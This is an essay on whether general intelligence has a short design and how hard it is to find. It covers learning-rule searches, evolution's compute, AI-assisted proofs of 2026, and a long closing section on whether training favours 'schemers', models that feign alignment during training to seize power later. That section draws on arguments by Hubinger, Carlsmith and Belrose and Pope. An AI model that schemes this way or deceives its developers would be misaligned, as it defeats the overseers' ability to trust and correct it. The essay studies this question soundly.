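In *The Iron Law Of Intelligence*, John Tooby (2015), a founder of evolutionary psychology, rejected the idea of a master algorithm. Evolutionary psychologists see the mind as a collection of evolved programs for problems such as choosing a mate or avoiding disease. Tooby's iron law is that any program that helps with one kind of problem is a handicap with others. On his account, general ability evolved as a bundle of many "idiot savants", each brilliant in its own domain and useless elsewhere.

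Tooby recognised that bundling programs creates problems. The system has to detect when each program helps and when it does harm. Programs that store information differently need a common format, and the system needs rules for which program takes priority. Tooby's example is a person halfway up a cliff, whose fear of falling conflicts with the need to keep climbing.

The iron law is plausible for a program that has stopped learning and has limited space. A circuit tuned to human faces gets worse at monkey faces. Tooby also applied the law to learning algorithms, but the essay gives no separate argument for this. The evidence since 2015 has gone against that extension. The same kind of network, trained with nearly the same code, now learns from text, images and chess games. It may well develop specialised circuits for each, but nobody has to design them.

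This affects how a program's length grows with its abilities. If Tooby is right, every new domain needs a new program from evolution or an engineer, and the design gets longer each time. If one learning rule can build the specialised circuits, a new domain requires more data and computation but hardly lengthens the design.

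## Whether a short design is easy to discover

Even if one learning rule can build all the specialised circuits that intelligence needs, somebody still has to find that rule. Some forecasts of sudden progress in AI treat this as the easy part because the rule is short. Spelled out, the argument has four steps:

1. General intelligence has a short description.
2. Short things take little work to find.
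3. So a small team could find the design without a large company's money.
4. Little work would remain after that, so AI would go from unimpressive to superhuman very quickly.

The second step treats a program's length as a measure of how hard it is to find. The factors of RSA-250 also had a short description, but finding them took 2,700 core-years. The fourth step similarly assumes that a short design needs little computation to run, but it might need months in a data centre before it does anything useful.

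The compute a search needs is roughly the number of candidates tried multiplied by the compute needed to test each one. Without guidance, each extra bit of program length doubles the number of candidates, as in Levin search, but if partly correct designs score higher than wrong ones, a search may find even a very long program. The compute needed for a test depends on how long a design must run before anyone can tell that it is good, which can't be inferred from program length.

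### A few insights or a lot of content

Eliezer Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson debated the question on the blog *Overcoming Bias* in late 2008. Yudkowsky thought a small group with a few deep insights might build an AI that could improve its own design and then overtake the rest of the world very quickly. One of his main examples, which Byrnes also cites, was the small evolutionary change between apes and humans.

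Hanson thought intelligence would consist mostly of content, an enormous stock of facts, skills and small tricks, each useful in a limited area. People accumulate content slowly, and projects can copy it or buy it from each other, so he expected no project to get far ahead of the rest. Hanson admired Cyc, a project begun in 1984 whose staff entered common-sense knowledge into a database by hand. Yudkowsky thought such a database was no substitute for a system that could learn.

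Language models support part of Yudkowsky's argument and part of Hanson's. Nobody enters the models' knowledge by hand, and the learning rule fits in Karpathy's 200 lines, which is closer to Yudkowsky's view. But a large model needs some 5 × 10¹³ bits of human text and 10²⁵ operations, and the 200 lines do very little without them. AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 program, learned the board game Go from self-play, without human examples, and within three days surpassed the version of AlphaGo that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol. Yudkowsky counted it as evidence for his side. Hanson replied that Go is one narrow domain, and that the dispute was about how many such tools a general system needs.

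DragonGod reaches a conclusion like Hanson's, but argues from the number of parts rather than the amount of content. *Is General Intelligence "Compact"?* adds an economic argument to the claim that an ensemble improves slowly. When people use predictions much as they would in betting, for example to sell insurance, DragonGod finds that the returns to further accuracy diminish exponentially. One investment would pay off in every domain if better prediction carried over between them, but in an ensemble it would not carry over. Investors would therefore soon find better uses for their money, and strongly superhuman AI might never be worth building. DragonGod allows for exceptions, such as winner-take-all markets, where a slight edge can be worth a great deal.

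That argument holds only if the specialised parts come from separate investments, and they don't if one learning rule generates them all. Companies have put most of their money into general models, which suggests they expect at least some gains to transfer.

### What Byrnes's forecast covers

In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes guesses that once an AI built on the cortex's learning algorithm does anything impressive, it will take only 0 to 30 person-years of research to reach superintelligence. The scenario *AI 2027* puts the same gap at millions of person-years. Byrnes also expects that training such an AI from scratch will take about one gaming graphics card and a thousandth of the computation that went into language models in 2022.

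The 0 to 30 person-years do not include the search for the algorithm. Byrnes says that search has already taken decades and billions of dollars, and in June 2025 he put general AI "probably 5–25 years" away. So he infers from a simple design that progress will be abrupt, but not that it will come soon.

An obvious reply is that the core of today's AI is also simple. Backpropagation, the backwards calculation in each of microgpt's training steps, is the chain rule of calculus. Attention, the central operation of the transformer, fits on one line:

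```
attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(Q·Kᵀ / √d) · V
```

Q, K and V are tables of numbers computed from the tokens, and d is the width of the first two. The formula scores how relevant each token is to each of the others, then takes an average weighted by those scores. Neither idea produced an immediate large improvement. David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams made backpropagation widely known in 1986, but a network trained this way didn't win the main image recognition contest by a wide margin until 2012. Transformers date from 2017 and improved over years as companies supplied more data and hardware.

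Byrnes can answer that the new algorithm will need so little computation that the hardware already exists. But then the forecast of abruptness depends on the algorithm needing little computation, and a short description is not evidence of that. The search for the algorithm would also take less computation. Google's PaLM, a language model from 2022, took about 2.5 × 10²⁴ operations to train, and a thousandth of that is 2.5 × 10²¹. One graphics card doing 10¹⁴ operations a second would need nearly ten months for a full run. For the cost of training Llama 3 70B, a company could test 4,000 such designs, which makes it harder to explain why nobody has found the right one.

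Byrnes concedes that profitable technologies rarely stay undiscovered for long, and lists some exceptions. These include wheels on suitcases and Bitcoin, but few people had been trying to invent those. A better example on the list is Judea Pearl's framework for reasoning about causes, because people had been confused about causation for decades before Pearl and others found a simple way to clear it up.

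### Letting computers search for learning rules

Several experiments have measured what it takes to find a learning rule automatically, and of these, *AutoML-Zero* (Real, Liang and colleagues, 2020) assumed the least. Each candidate was a program with one part that set up its memory, one that made a prediction, and one that learned from the right answer. Each part was a list of basic instructions, such as adding two vectors or multiplying a vector by a matrix, and no instruction computed a gradient. An evolutionary search copied good programs, changed the copies at random, and discarded the oldest programs.

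On data that a small neural network had labelled, the search rediscovered a two-layer network trained by backpropagation. The search then evolved programs to tell two kinds of object apart in a simplified image task. The best program had at most a few dozen instructions and was right 84.1 per cent of the time, compared with 82.2 per cent for a standard two-layer network and 77.7 per cent for a linear method.

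Real and colleagues reported that an accurate program could be as rare as one in 10¹² candidates. That is about 40 bits of blind search, which was feasible because the tasks were tiny and one processor core could test thousands of programs a second. At a minute per test, a trillion tests would have taken about two million core-years. People had also chosen the programs' three-part structure and supplied ready-made vectors and matrices.

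Chen, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms*, searched for something narrower, the optimiser, which is the rule that turns gradients into changes in the weights. They started from AdamW, the usual choice, and offered the search 45 mathematical functions. Each search produced 200,000 to 300,000 programs, and the ten searches together took about 3,000 days of work by Google's AI chips. After the researchers had removed the superfluous lines by hand, the winner, called Lion, came down to this:

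```
u = sign(b1*m + (1 - b1)*g)
m = b2*m + (1 - b2)*g
w = w - lr*(u + wd*w)
```

Here g is the gradient, m is a running average of past gradients, w is a weight, and the other four names are settings. In the researchers' tests, Lion cut the computation needed to train some image models by up to a factor of five, and it did about as well as AdamW or slightly better on language models.

The three lines have 71 characters, or 568 bits. A blind search through programs of that length would take around 10¹⁷¹ attempts, but the actual search took two or three million. Most of the difference comes from what people supplied, especially a starting point that was already good. When the researchers tried two million random programs instead, none was as good as AdamW.

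*Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (Oh, Farquhar and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper published in *Nature*, represents the learning rule as a neural network instead of a short program. The network takes in an agent's recent predictions, actions and rewards, and outputs targets towards which the agent adjusts. To improve the rule, the system let many agents learn to play video games, then worked backwards through their learning to calculate how a small change in each of the network's weights would have altered their later scores. The search could therefore use small gains in score to adjust all the weights at once.

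The search with 57 Atari games took 64 hours on 1,024 processor cores. The best rule appeared after the equivalent of about three ordinary training runs on the whole set of games. It beat every earlier rule, including that of DeepMind's own MuZero, both on those games and on a set not used in the search. People had supplied backpropagation, the form of the targets and the design of the network whose weights make up the rule. Because it consists of those weights, the rule is far longer than Lion, and nobody has reduced it to a formula. If the chips ran at top speed, the searches for Lion and the Atari rule each used about 10²² operations.

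AI agents can now also propose the changes. In March 2026, Karpathy let one work on nanochat's training code for about two days. It tried some 700 changes and kept about 20, which together reduced the time to train a model as good as GPT-2 from 2.02 hours to 1.80. The changes it kept were mostly better settings and small repairs, such as adding a missing scale factor in the attention step. The agent needed so few attempts because it had learned from the published work of thousands of researchers, an example of Hanson's accumulated content.

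These searches succeeded where each test took little compute or where people had already fixed most of the design. AutoML-Zero's rediscovery of backpropagation comes closest to finding a core of intelligence from scratch, and its problems were small enough that each test took a fraction of a second.

### What evolution spent

Evolution did find a general intelligence, and Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report, *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, estimated how much computation that took. Cotra assumed that about 10²¹ animals with nervous systems were alive at any time over a billion years, and that the average one did about 10⁴ operations a second, roughly as many as a tiny worm. The total is on the order of 10⁴¹ operations, or 10¹⁹ times as many as the search for Lion used. A machine doing 10¹⁸ operations a second would need about three quadrillion years to do them.

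Earlier, Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom (2012) had calculated in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* that a computer would need to perform between 10³¹ and 10⁴⁴ operations a second to repeat the process in one year. The figure depends mainly on how much detail a simulated neuron needs.

Cotra's figure is far smaller than the number of steps blind search would need. Since 10⁴¹ is about 2¹³⁶, Levin search could reach programs of at most 136 bits in that many steps. Kurzweil estimates that the brain's share of the genome is 200 million bits. Evolution could find something that long because each small improvement helped an animal survive, whereas blind search gets no feedback from partial success.

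People often use the estimate as an upper bound on the computation needed to find general intelligence, but it leaves out the computation needed to simulate the animals' bodies and surroundings. It is also subject to a selection effect, because only planets where evolution produced intelligent life have anyone to make the estimate. If one suitable planet in a million produces intelligent life, the expected computation is a million times higher. Shulman and Bostrom point out that octopuses and crows evolved flexible problem-solving separately from primates, which suggests that at least those abilities were not a fluke.

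In other ways, the figure is too high. Natural selection selects for reproduction rather than intelligence, and most of the 10⁴¹ operations took place in creatures like worms. Engineers can aim for intelligence directly and copy ideas from one design to another. Nobody knows how many of the 41 orders of magnitude these advantages save.

### The Riemann hypothesis

*Foom & Doom 1* answers the objection that somebody would already have found a simple core of intelligence by comparing such a core to a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. This 1859 conjecture, which bears on how evenly the prime numbers are spread, still had no proof in 2025 despite a million-dollar prize. Byrnes added that the difficulty of finding a proof didn't show that it had to be intricate, since many proofs look elegant in hindsight.

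On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis found with the company's model Claude. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) gives its length as about 17 million lines of Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check. Five days later, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, released a version of about 76,000 lines, which is still nearly ten times the length of nanochat.

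The shorter version required writing up the whole argument again. Jay (2026) reports in *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行* that volunteers could remove only about 8 per cent of the original by deleting unused code. The final argument took up 6.6 per cent of the original, and the rest built the tools for it, many of them established theories that Lean's standard library lacked. The short version also relies on that library, which has about 2.5 million lines by Jay's figures. The length of a proof therefore depends on what one takes as given, much as K depends on the reference machine.

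A short, complete proof of the Riemann hypothesis may yet appear. *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) quotes Alpöge's guess that most of the original proof was unnecessary. *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (Holtz, 2026) gives a short derivation but leaves a key arithmetic bound unproved.

The shortest proof has low Kolmogorov complexity, however many pages it fills, because a program of at most a few thousand lines could find it by checking all possible texts in order of length. But if the proof is a million bits long, the program may have to check 2^1,000,000 texts.

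Only some details of how much work the search took are public. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises the timeline in Alpöge's announcement, which runs for 41 days, from a related OpenAI result on 6 October to the finished proof on 16 November. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) describes months of repeated work with Claude under expert guidance. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* notes that the result, unlike other recent ones by AI, seems to have required the human's expertise.

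Alpöge has not disclosed the computing power used, as Grey Enlightenment's *You couldn’t have proved the Riemann hypothesis on a $200/month Claude/GPT plan* (2026) points out. An earlier attempt gives some idea of the scale. It failed to prove the hypothesis but improved a bound on how many zeros obey it, according to Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026). Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026) reports that this partial result took 31 million output tokens and a day and a half of work by about 60 copies of Claude. At four characters per token and 40 characters per line, writing out 17 million lines would take about 170 million tokens, not counting failed attempts.

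The outcome supports Byrnes on one point, that a solution can be within reach even after well over a century of failure with a large prize on offer. The solution also came far sooner than most people expected. Williams (2026) recalls in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* that the mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050. A panel of skilled forecasters had put the chance that any further Millennium Prize problem would be solved by the end of the year at 10 per cent.

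But Torres cites the number theorist Filippo Nuccio's view that the proof draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years. So the proof, at least in any form known so far, is not a simple idea that everyone had missed. It looks more like Hanson's slow accumulation of content, followed by a sudden result once an AI could put the pieces together. A breakthrough can therefore be sudden even when what it produces is long.

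The Jacobian conjecture fits Byrnes's point better, because its counterexample was short but very hard to find. The conjecture is that a function made of polynomials must be reversible if a certain measure of how it stretches space is the same non-zero number everywhere. Mathematicians had worked on it for decades when Alpöge, using Claude, found a counterexample in July 2026, as Smithsonian magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* reports. According to Monash Lens' *hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx*, the function is short enough for a single social media post, and other mathematicians could easily verify it.

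Both results came from a language model working with an expert. This counts against another of Byrnes's expectations, that language models would help find the new algorithm only in the way that earlier research tools, such as the programming library PyTorch, had helped. If language models can reduce the work of searching for learning algorithms as they have for proofs, researchers could find the missing algorithm sooner, whether it is short or long.

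Learning algorithms are harder to check than proofs, however. According to Jay, an ordinary computer can build and check the 76,000-line proof in one or two hours and give a yes-or-no answer. No such program can certify that a learning algorithm will become generally intelligent. Someone has to train it to find out, which could take a graphics card most of a year even on Byrnes's optimistic figures.

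## Shortest program or smallest circuit: arguments about what training produces

A learning rule and training data do not determine how the trained system will behave, because many networks fit the same data. *How likely is deceptive alignment?* (Hubinger, 2022) borrows an example from Ajeya Cotra in which a network learns to tell blue shapes of one kind from red shapes of another, and then somebody swaps the colours. A network that goes by colour and one that goes by shape would both classify the training data perfectly, but training always produces the one that goes by colour.

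The question matters more if the trained system has goals. An AI might do well in training because it wants what its developers want, or it might want something else and do well only to gain power later. *Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) calls the second kind a schemer. A schemer would behave in training just like an AI that shares its developers' goals, so several researchers have tried to work out from theory which of the two training favours. The answer may depend on whether training favours short programs or small amounts of computation.

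### A search and a table

A circuit is a fixed network of gates with no loops, where each gate combines two bits into one. If a program repeats an operation a hundred times, the code for it appears once, but a circuit needs a hundred copies of the gates. The shortest program for a task can therefore work very differently from the smallest circuit.

Suppose the task is to decide whether a whole number n from 2 to 255 is prime. In Python, this is enough:

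```
all(n%d for d in range(2,n))
```

The program works out each answer by trying every possible divisor. It has 28 characters, or 224 bits. A program that lists the 54 primes and checks whether n is among them has 192 characters, or 1,536 bits.

Counting gates reverses the order. A circuit that ran the same search would need to divide by each of the 253 possible divisors, and each division would take roughly 500 gates. A circuit that stores the answers needs at most 84 gates in total. The input number has eight binary digits. Three of the first seven digits select one of eight small tables, and the other four are the input to that table. Each table needs at most seven gates, which makes 56 for all eight, and the selection takes 21. Another seven gates reject the even numbers other than 2.

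| Method | Bits of code | Gates |
|---|---|---|
| Try every divisor | 224 | about 130,000 |
| Store the answers | 1,536 | at most 84 |

For larger numbers, storing the answers takes a larger circuit than computing them, because each extra binary digit roughly doubles the table. For numbers of 64 binary digits, the table would take on the order of 10¹⁷ gates, while a circuit for a standard primality test might take 10⁸.

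Scheming resembles the search because the system works out as it runs that good behaviour serves its goal. A circuit with few gates would omit that reasoning and produce the behaviour directly.

### Can the smallest circuit have goals of its own?

In *Open question*, Christiano (2018) asked whether this intuition holds in general. Christiano used "daemon" for a system that solves a problem only because doing so happens to serve its own goals, and that may stop when circumstances change. Christiano was fairly convinced that Solomonoff induction has a problem with daemons, on the intuition that it allows too much computation, but suspected that the smallest circuit for a problem is never a daemon. If a daemon reasons about whether to predict well and concludes that it should, a circuit that skips the reasoning and just predicts has fewer gates and can't later reach the opposite conclusion.

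This argument is difficult to turn into a proof. Nobody has a precise definition of a daemon, and even with one, the natural proof would have to give a method for shrinking any daemon into a smaller circuit that solves the same problem. Cryptography might scramble a daemon so thoroughly that no efficient method could separate the useful part from the rest.

Christiano saw the question mainly as a way to develop better concepts, since almost all realistic learning methods strongly favour simplicity. Neural networks, for example, use the same weights in many places, which shortens the description without reducing the computation, as a loop does in a program.

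Hubinger (2019), in *Are minimal circuits deceptive?*, argued that the smallest circuit can be deceptive after all. The argument runs as follows:

1. Take a varied set of tasks, such as classifying images after seeing some labelled examples. Assume that the smallest circuit for the whole set runs a learning algorithm on each task and then follows the policy that the algorithm finds.
2. Assume that on one of these tasks, the algorithm finds a deceptive policy.
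3. Combine all the tasks into a single large one. Its smallest circuit contains the same learning algorithm, so it behaves deceptively on some inputs.

The outer circuit is as small as possible, but the policies it finds may not be, because the smallest circuit that can search for policies does not always find the smallest one.

A commenter pointed out that the formal proof uses no facts about deception or learning. It would work for any other property, so the argument depends entirely on whether its assumptions are realistic. Another commenter doubted that the smallest circuit would contain a learning algorithm at all, since it could contain the finished policies instead. Hubinger replied that a learning algorithm stays the same size as the number of tasks grows, while a table of policies keeps growing. The same happens with prime numbers, where a table is smaller than an algorithm at eight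 digits but much larger at 64. The second commenter agreed about tables but still expected the fastest solution to consist of very good direct heuristics.

### How much length a schemer saves

In the 2022 talk, Hubinger compared schemers and honest models by both standards. He assumed that training is demanding enough that every surviving model understands the world and what its developers want. Each model has three parts: a picture of the world, a method of planning, and a goal. If only the goal differs, the schemer has the shortest description. An honest model's goal has to match what the developers want, which may be complicated, whereas a schemer can have any long-term goal, including a simple one such as collecting gold coins. The difference in length grows as the developers' wishes become more complicated.

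The schemer does worse on speed because it has to reason from its goal of getting gold coins to the conclusion that it should behave well for now, while the honest model acts directly on its goal.

Hubinger doubts that developers could exploit this by selecting for speed, because the resulting models would generalise badly. The evidence is that, among translation models of different sizes, errors on new text were worst at about the size where a model first became large enough to fit its training data. Hubinger concludes that real-world data follow short rules rather than fast ones. But a network's size limits the length of its weight file as well as its computation, so the experiment doesn't cleanly separate the two standards.

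Hubinger did not know how many bits a schemer saves. An advantage of ten bits might be easy to overcome, while one of 10,000 might require a fundamentally different way of training.

Carlsmith estimated how many parameters a schemer could save by having a simpler goal than honesty. Suppose a model has a trillion parameters, spends at most 1 per cent of them on concepts as complex as honesty, and knows at least 10,000 such concepts. Each concept then takes at most a million parameters, or a millionth of the model. The actual saving would be smaller, because a schemer also has to understand what its developers want. The honest model needs only something extra that makes an existing concept its goal, and 50 bits are enough to pick out any one of 2⁵⁰ concepts.

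To estimate the effect of speed, Carlsmith imagined a network that performs up to 10,000 steps in sequence for each input. If a schemer needs ten steps to decide to behave well, it uses 0.1 per cent of its computation on that decision. It saves at most 0.0001 per cent of its parameters. Carlsmith therefore guessed that speed matters more, but thought both effects could easily be outweighed by other influences, such as how early the developers stop training.

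This comparison gives a share of the parameters the same weight as an equal share of the computation. Levin complexity, which adds the logarithm of running time to program length, weighs them very differently. On that measure, 0.1 per cent more computation adds 0.0014 bits to a schemer's complexity, while its simpler goal removes up to 50 bits. If training chose among programs as the universal prior does, halving the probability for each extra bit, a 50-bit advantage would make the schemer about 10¹⁵ times as likely. So Carlsmith's estimates can support either conclusion, and nobody has measured how real training weighs simplicity against computation.

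The estimate for speed also assumes that the model decides again for every input. Many current models write thousands of tokens before they answer. If a schemer decided once, in ten steps, and kept to that decision for 10,000 tokens, the loss would fall to 0.00001 per cent. But the schemer would have to keep checking whether it was time to act. Carlsmith expects this checking to take much more thought, at least while people monitor the model closely and set traps for it.

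### What should the argument count?

A simpler argument for expecting scheming is that far more goals would lead an AI to scheme than would lead it to do well in training for other reasons. Carlsmith finds a loose version of this more persuasive than the arguments from length or speed. He puts the overall probability of scheming at about 25 per cent for a model that is somewhat better than human, has coherent goals, understands its own situation, and was trained by standard methods on varied, long-term tasks.

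Belrose and Pope (2024) reply in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* that the same reasoning would show that neural networks never generalise. In one experiment, a network learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 of the 100 million possible pairs, even though nearly all functions that fit those examples are useless on new pairs. Such a function can give any answers to the other 99,999,008 pairs.

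Networks can represent the useless functions too. Tom Goldstein and colleagues trained image classifiers to fit their training data and fail on everything else. Ordinary training avoided these networks, though their weights were often close to the ones it finds. Training changes the weights in a series of small steps, called gradient descent, and Belrose and Pope conclude that the number of possible schemers means little without an account of where those steps lead. They put the probability that scheming arises spontaneously at perhaps 0.1 per cent or less.

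In the discussion of the essay, Hubinger objected that it counted functions when it should have counted programs. Another commenter gave the example of a network that can hold the equivalent of a one-megabyte program. If a table of the training data takes up half of it, the other four million bits can have any values, so there are 2^4,000,000 such programs. If a general rule takes up only 1,000 bytes, 7,992,000 bits are free, and there are 2^7,992,000 programs. Counted this way, almost all the programs that fit the data contain the short rule, so the argument implies that networks will generalise.

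This answers the comparison with memorising, but it makes the counting argument an argument about length again. It also assumes that training picks programs roughly in proportion to their number. One of the essay's authors saw no reason for such reasoning about abstract computers to apply to neural networks. The essay mentions two features of real networks that might make scheming less likely. Deep networks behave like collections of shallower ones, which makes long chains of reasoning hard to implement. They also favour functions whose output changes little when the input changes, whereas a schemer has to change its behaviour drastically in response to subtle clues.

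In a later reply to another commenter on the essay, Steven Byrnes addressed the objection that deception is more complicated than honesty because it involves long-term planning. Byrnes argued that this matters little for powerful AI, since anyone who assumes that an AI can plan far ahead and deceive people has already assumed that training can produce those abilities. Byrnes agreed that deception takes extra computation, because a deceiver has to keep track of both the truth and its story, but thought this might be only infinitesimal evidence against scheming.

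Hubinger's talk also includes an argument about the route that training takes. Early on, a model picks up goals that only roughly match what its developers want. Correcting them takes many steps, each with a smaller benefit than the last. But once the model understands how training works, a single change, making its existing goals long-term, gives it a reason to do everything the developers reward. Gradient descent would favour that change because it improves performance quickly. This argument provides the required account of where training goes, though Hubinger offers no experiment in which a network took this route.

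One commenter cites an experiment that suggests the route can be easy to alter. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on a video game in which the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. The agent learned to go right and ignored the coin when it was elsewhere. Moving the coin in a couple of per cent of the training levels was enough to fix this. However, the agent was far too simple to scheme, and a schemer would have gone for the coin in training wherever it was.

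*Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) explains the disagreement with Bertrand's paradox, which asks how likely a random line across a circle is to be longer than the side of an equilateral triangle that just fits inside the circle. The answer is 1/3 if one picks the line's two endpoints at random, 1/4 if one picks its midpoint at random within the circle, and 1/2 if one picks a random point along a radius and draws the line through it at right angles to the radius. The question has no correct answer until somebody specifies how to pick the line, and the essay argues that the same is true of an AI's goals.

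A commenter answered that friendly goals would be rare under almost any method of picking goals, such as picking from all possible settings of a huge transformer's weights. The essay's author replied that very few of the possible DNA sequences for a creature cleverer than a mouse would give it legs, yet evolution easily produces legs.

### Tasks where both answers are known

For small tasks, researchers can work out a short program and a small circuit and compare them with what training produces. In modular addition, trained networks use rotation rather than the 72-bit rule or the three-ReLU circuit that would implement it, probably because even a faint version of rotation helps. On parity, training did not find the 870-bit solution even when Shaw and colleagues directly rewarded short descriptions. Both results support Belrose and Pope's view that one has to study gradient descent itself,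 although these networks had nothing resembling a goal.

The computing budget also affects which algorithms training finds. In Finzi and colleagues' experiment with rule 54, the best networks relied on learned shortcuts when the budget was small and probably on the short rule itself when it was large. Hubinger expects a similar shift as models grow in general, because more computation lets training find algorithms that are shorter but slower. If that is right, any protection against scheming that comes from favoring fast algorithms will weaken in larger models.
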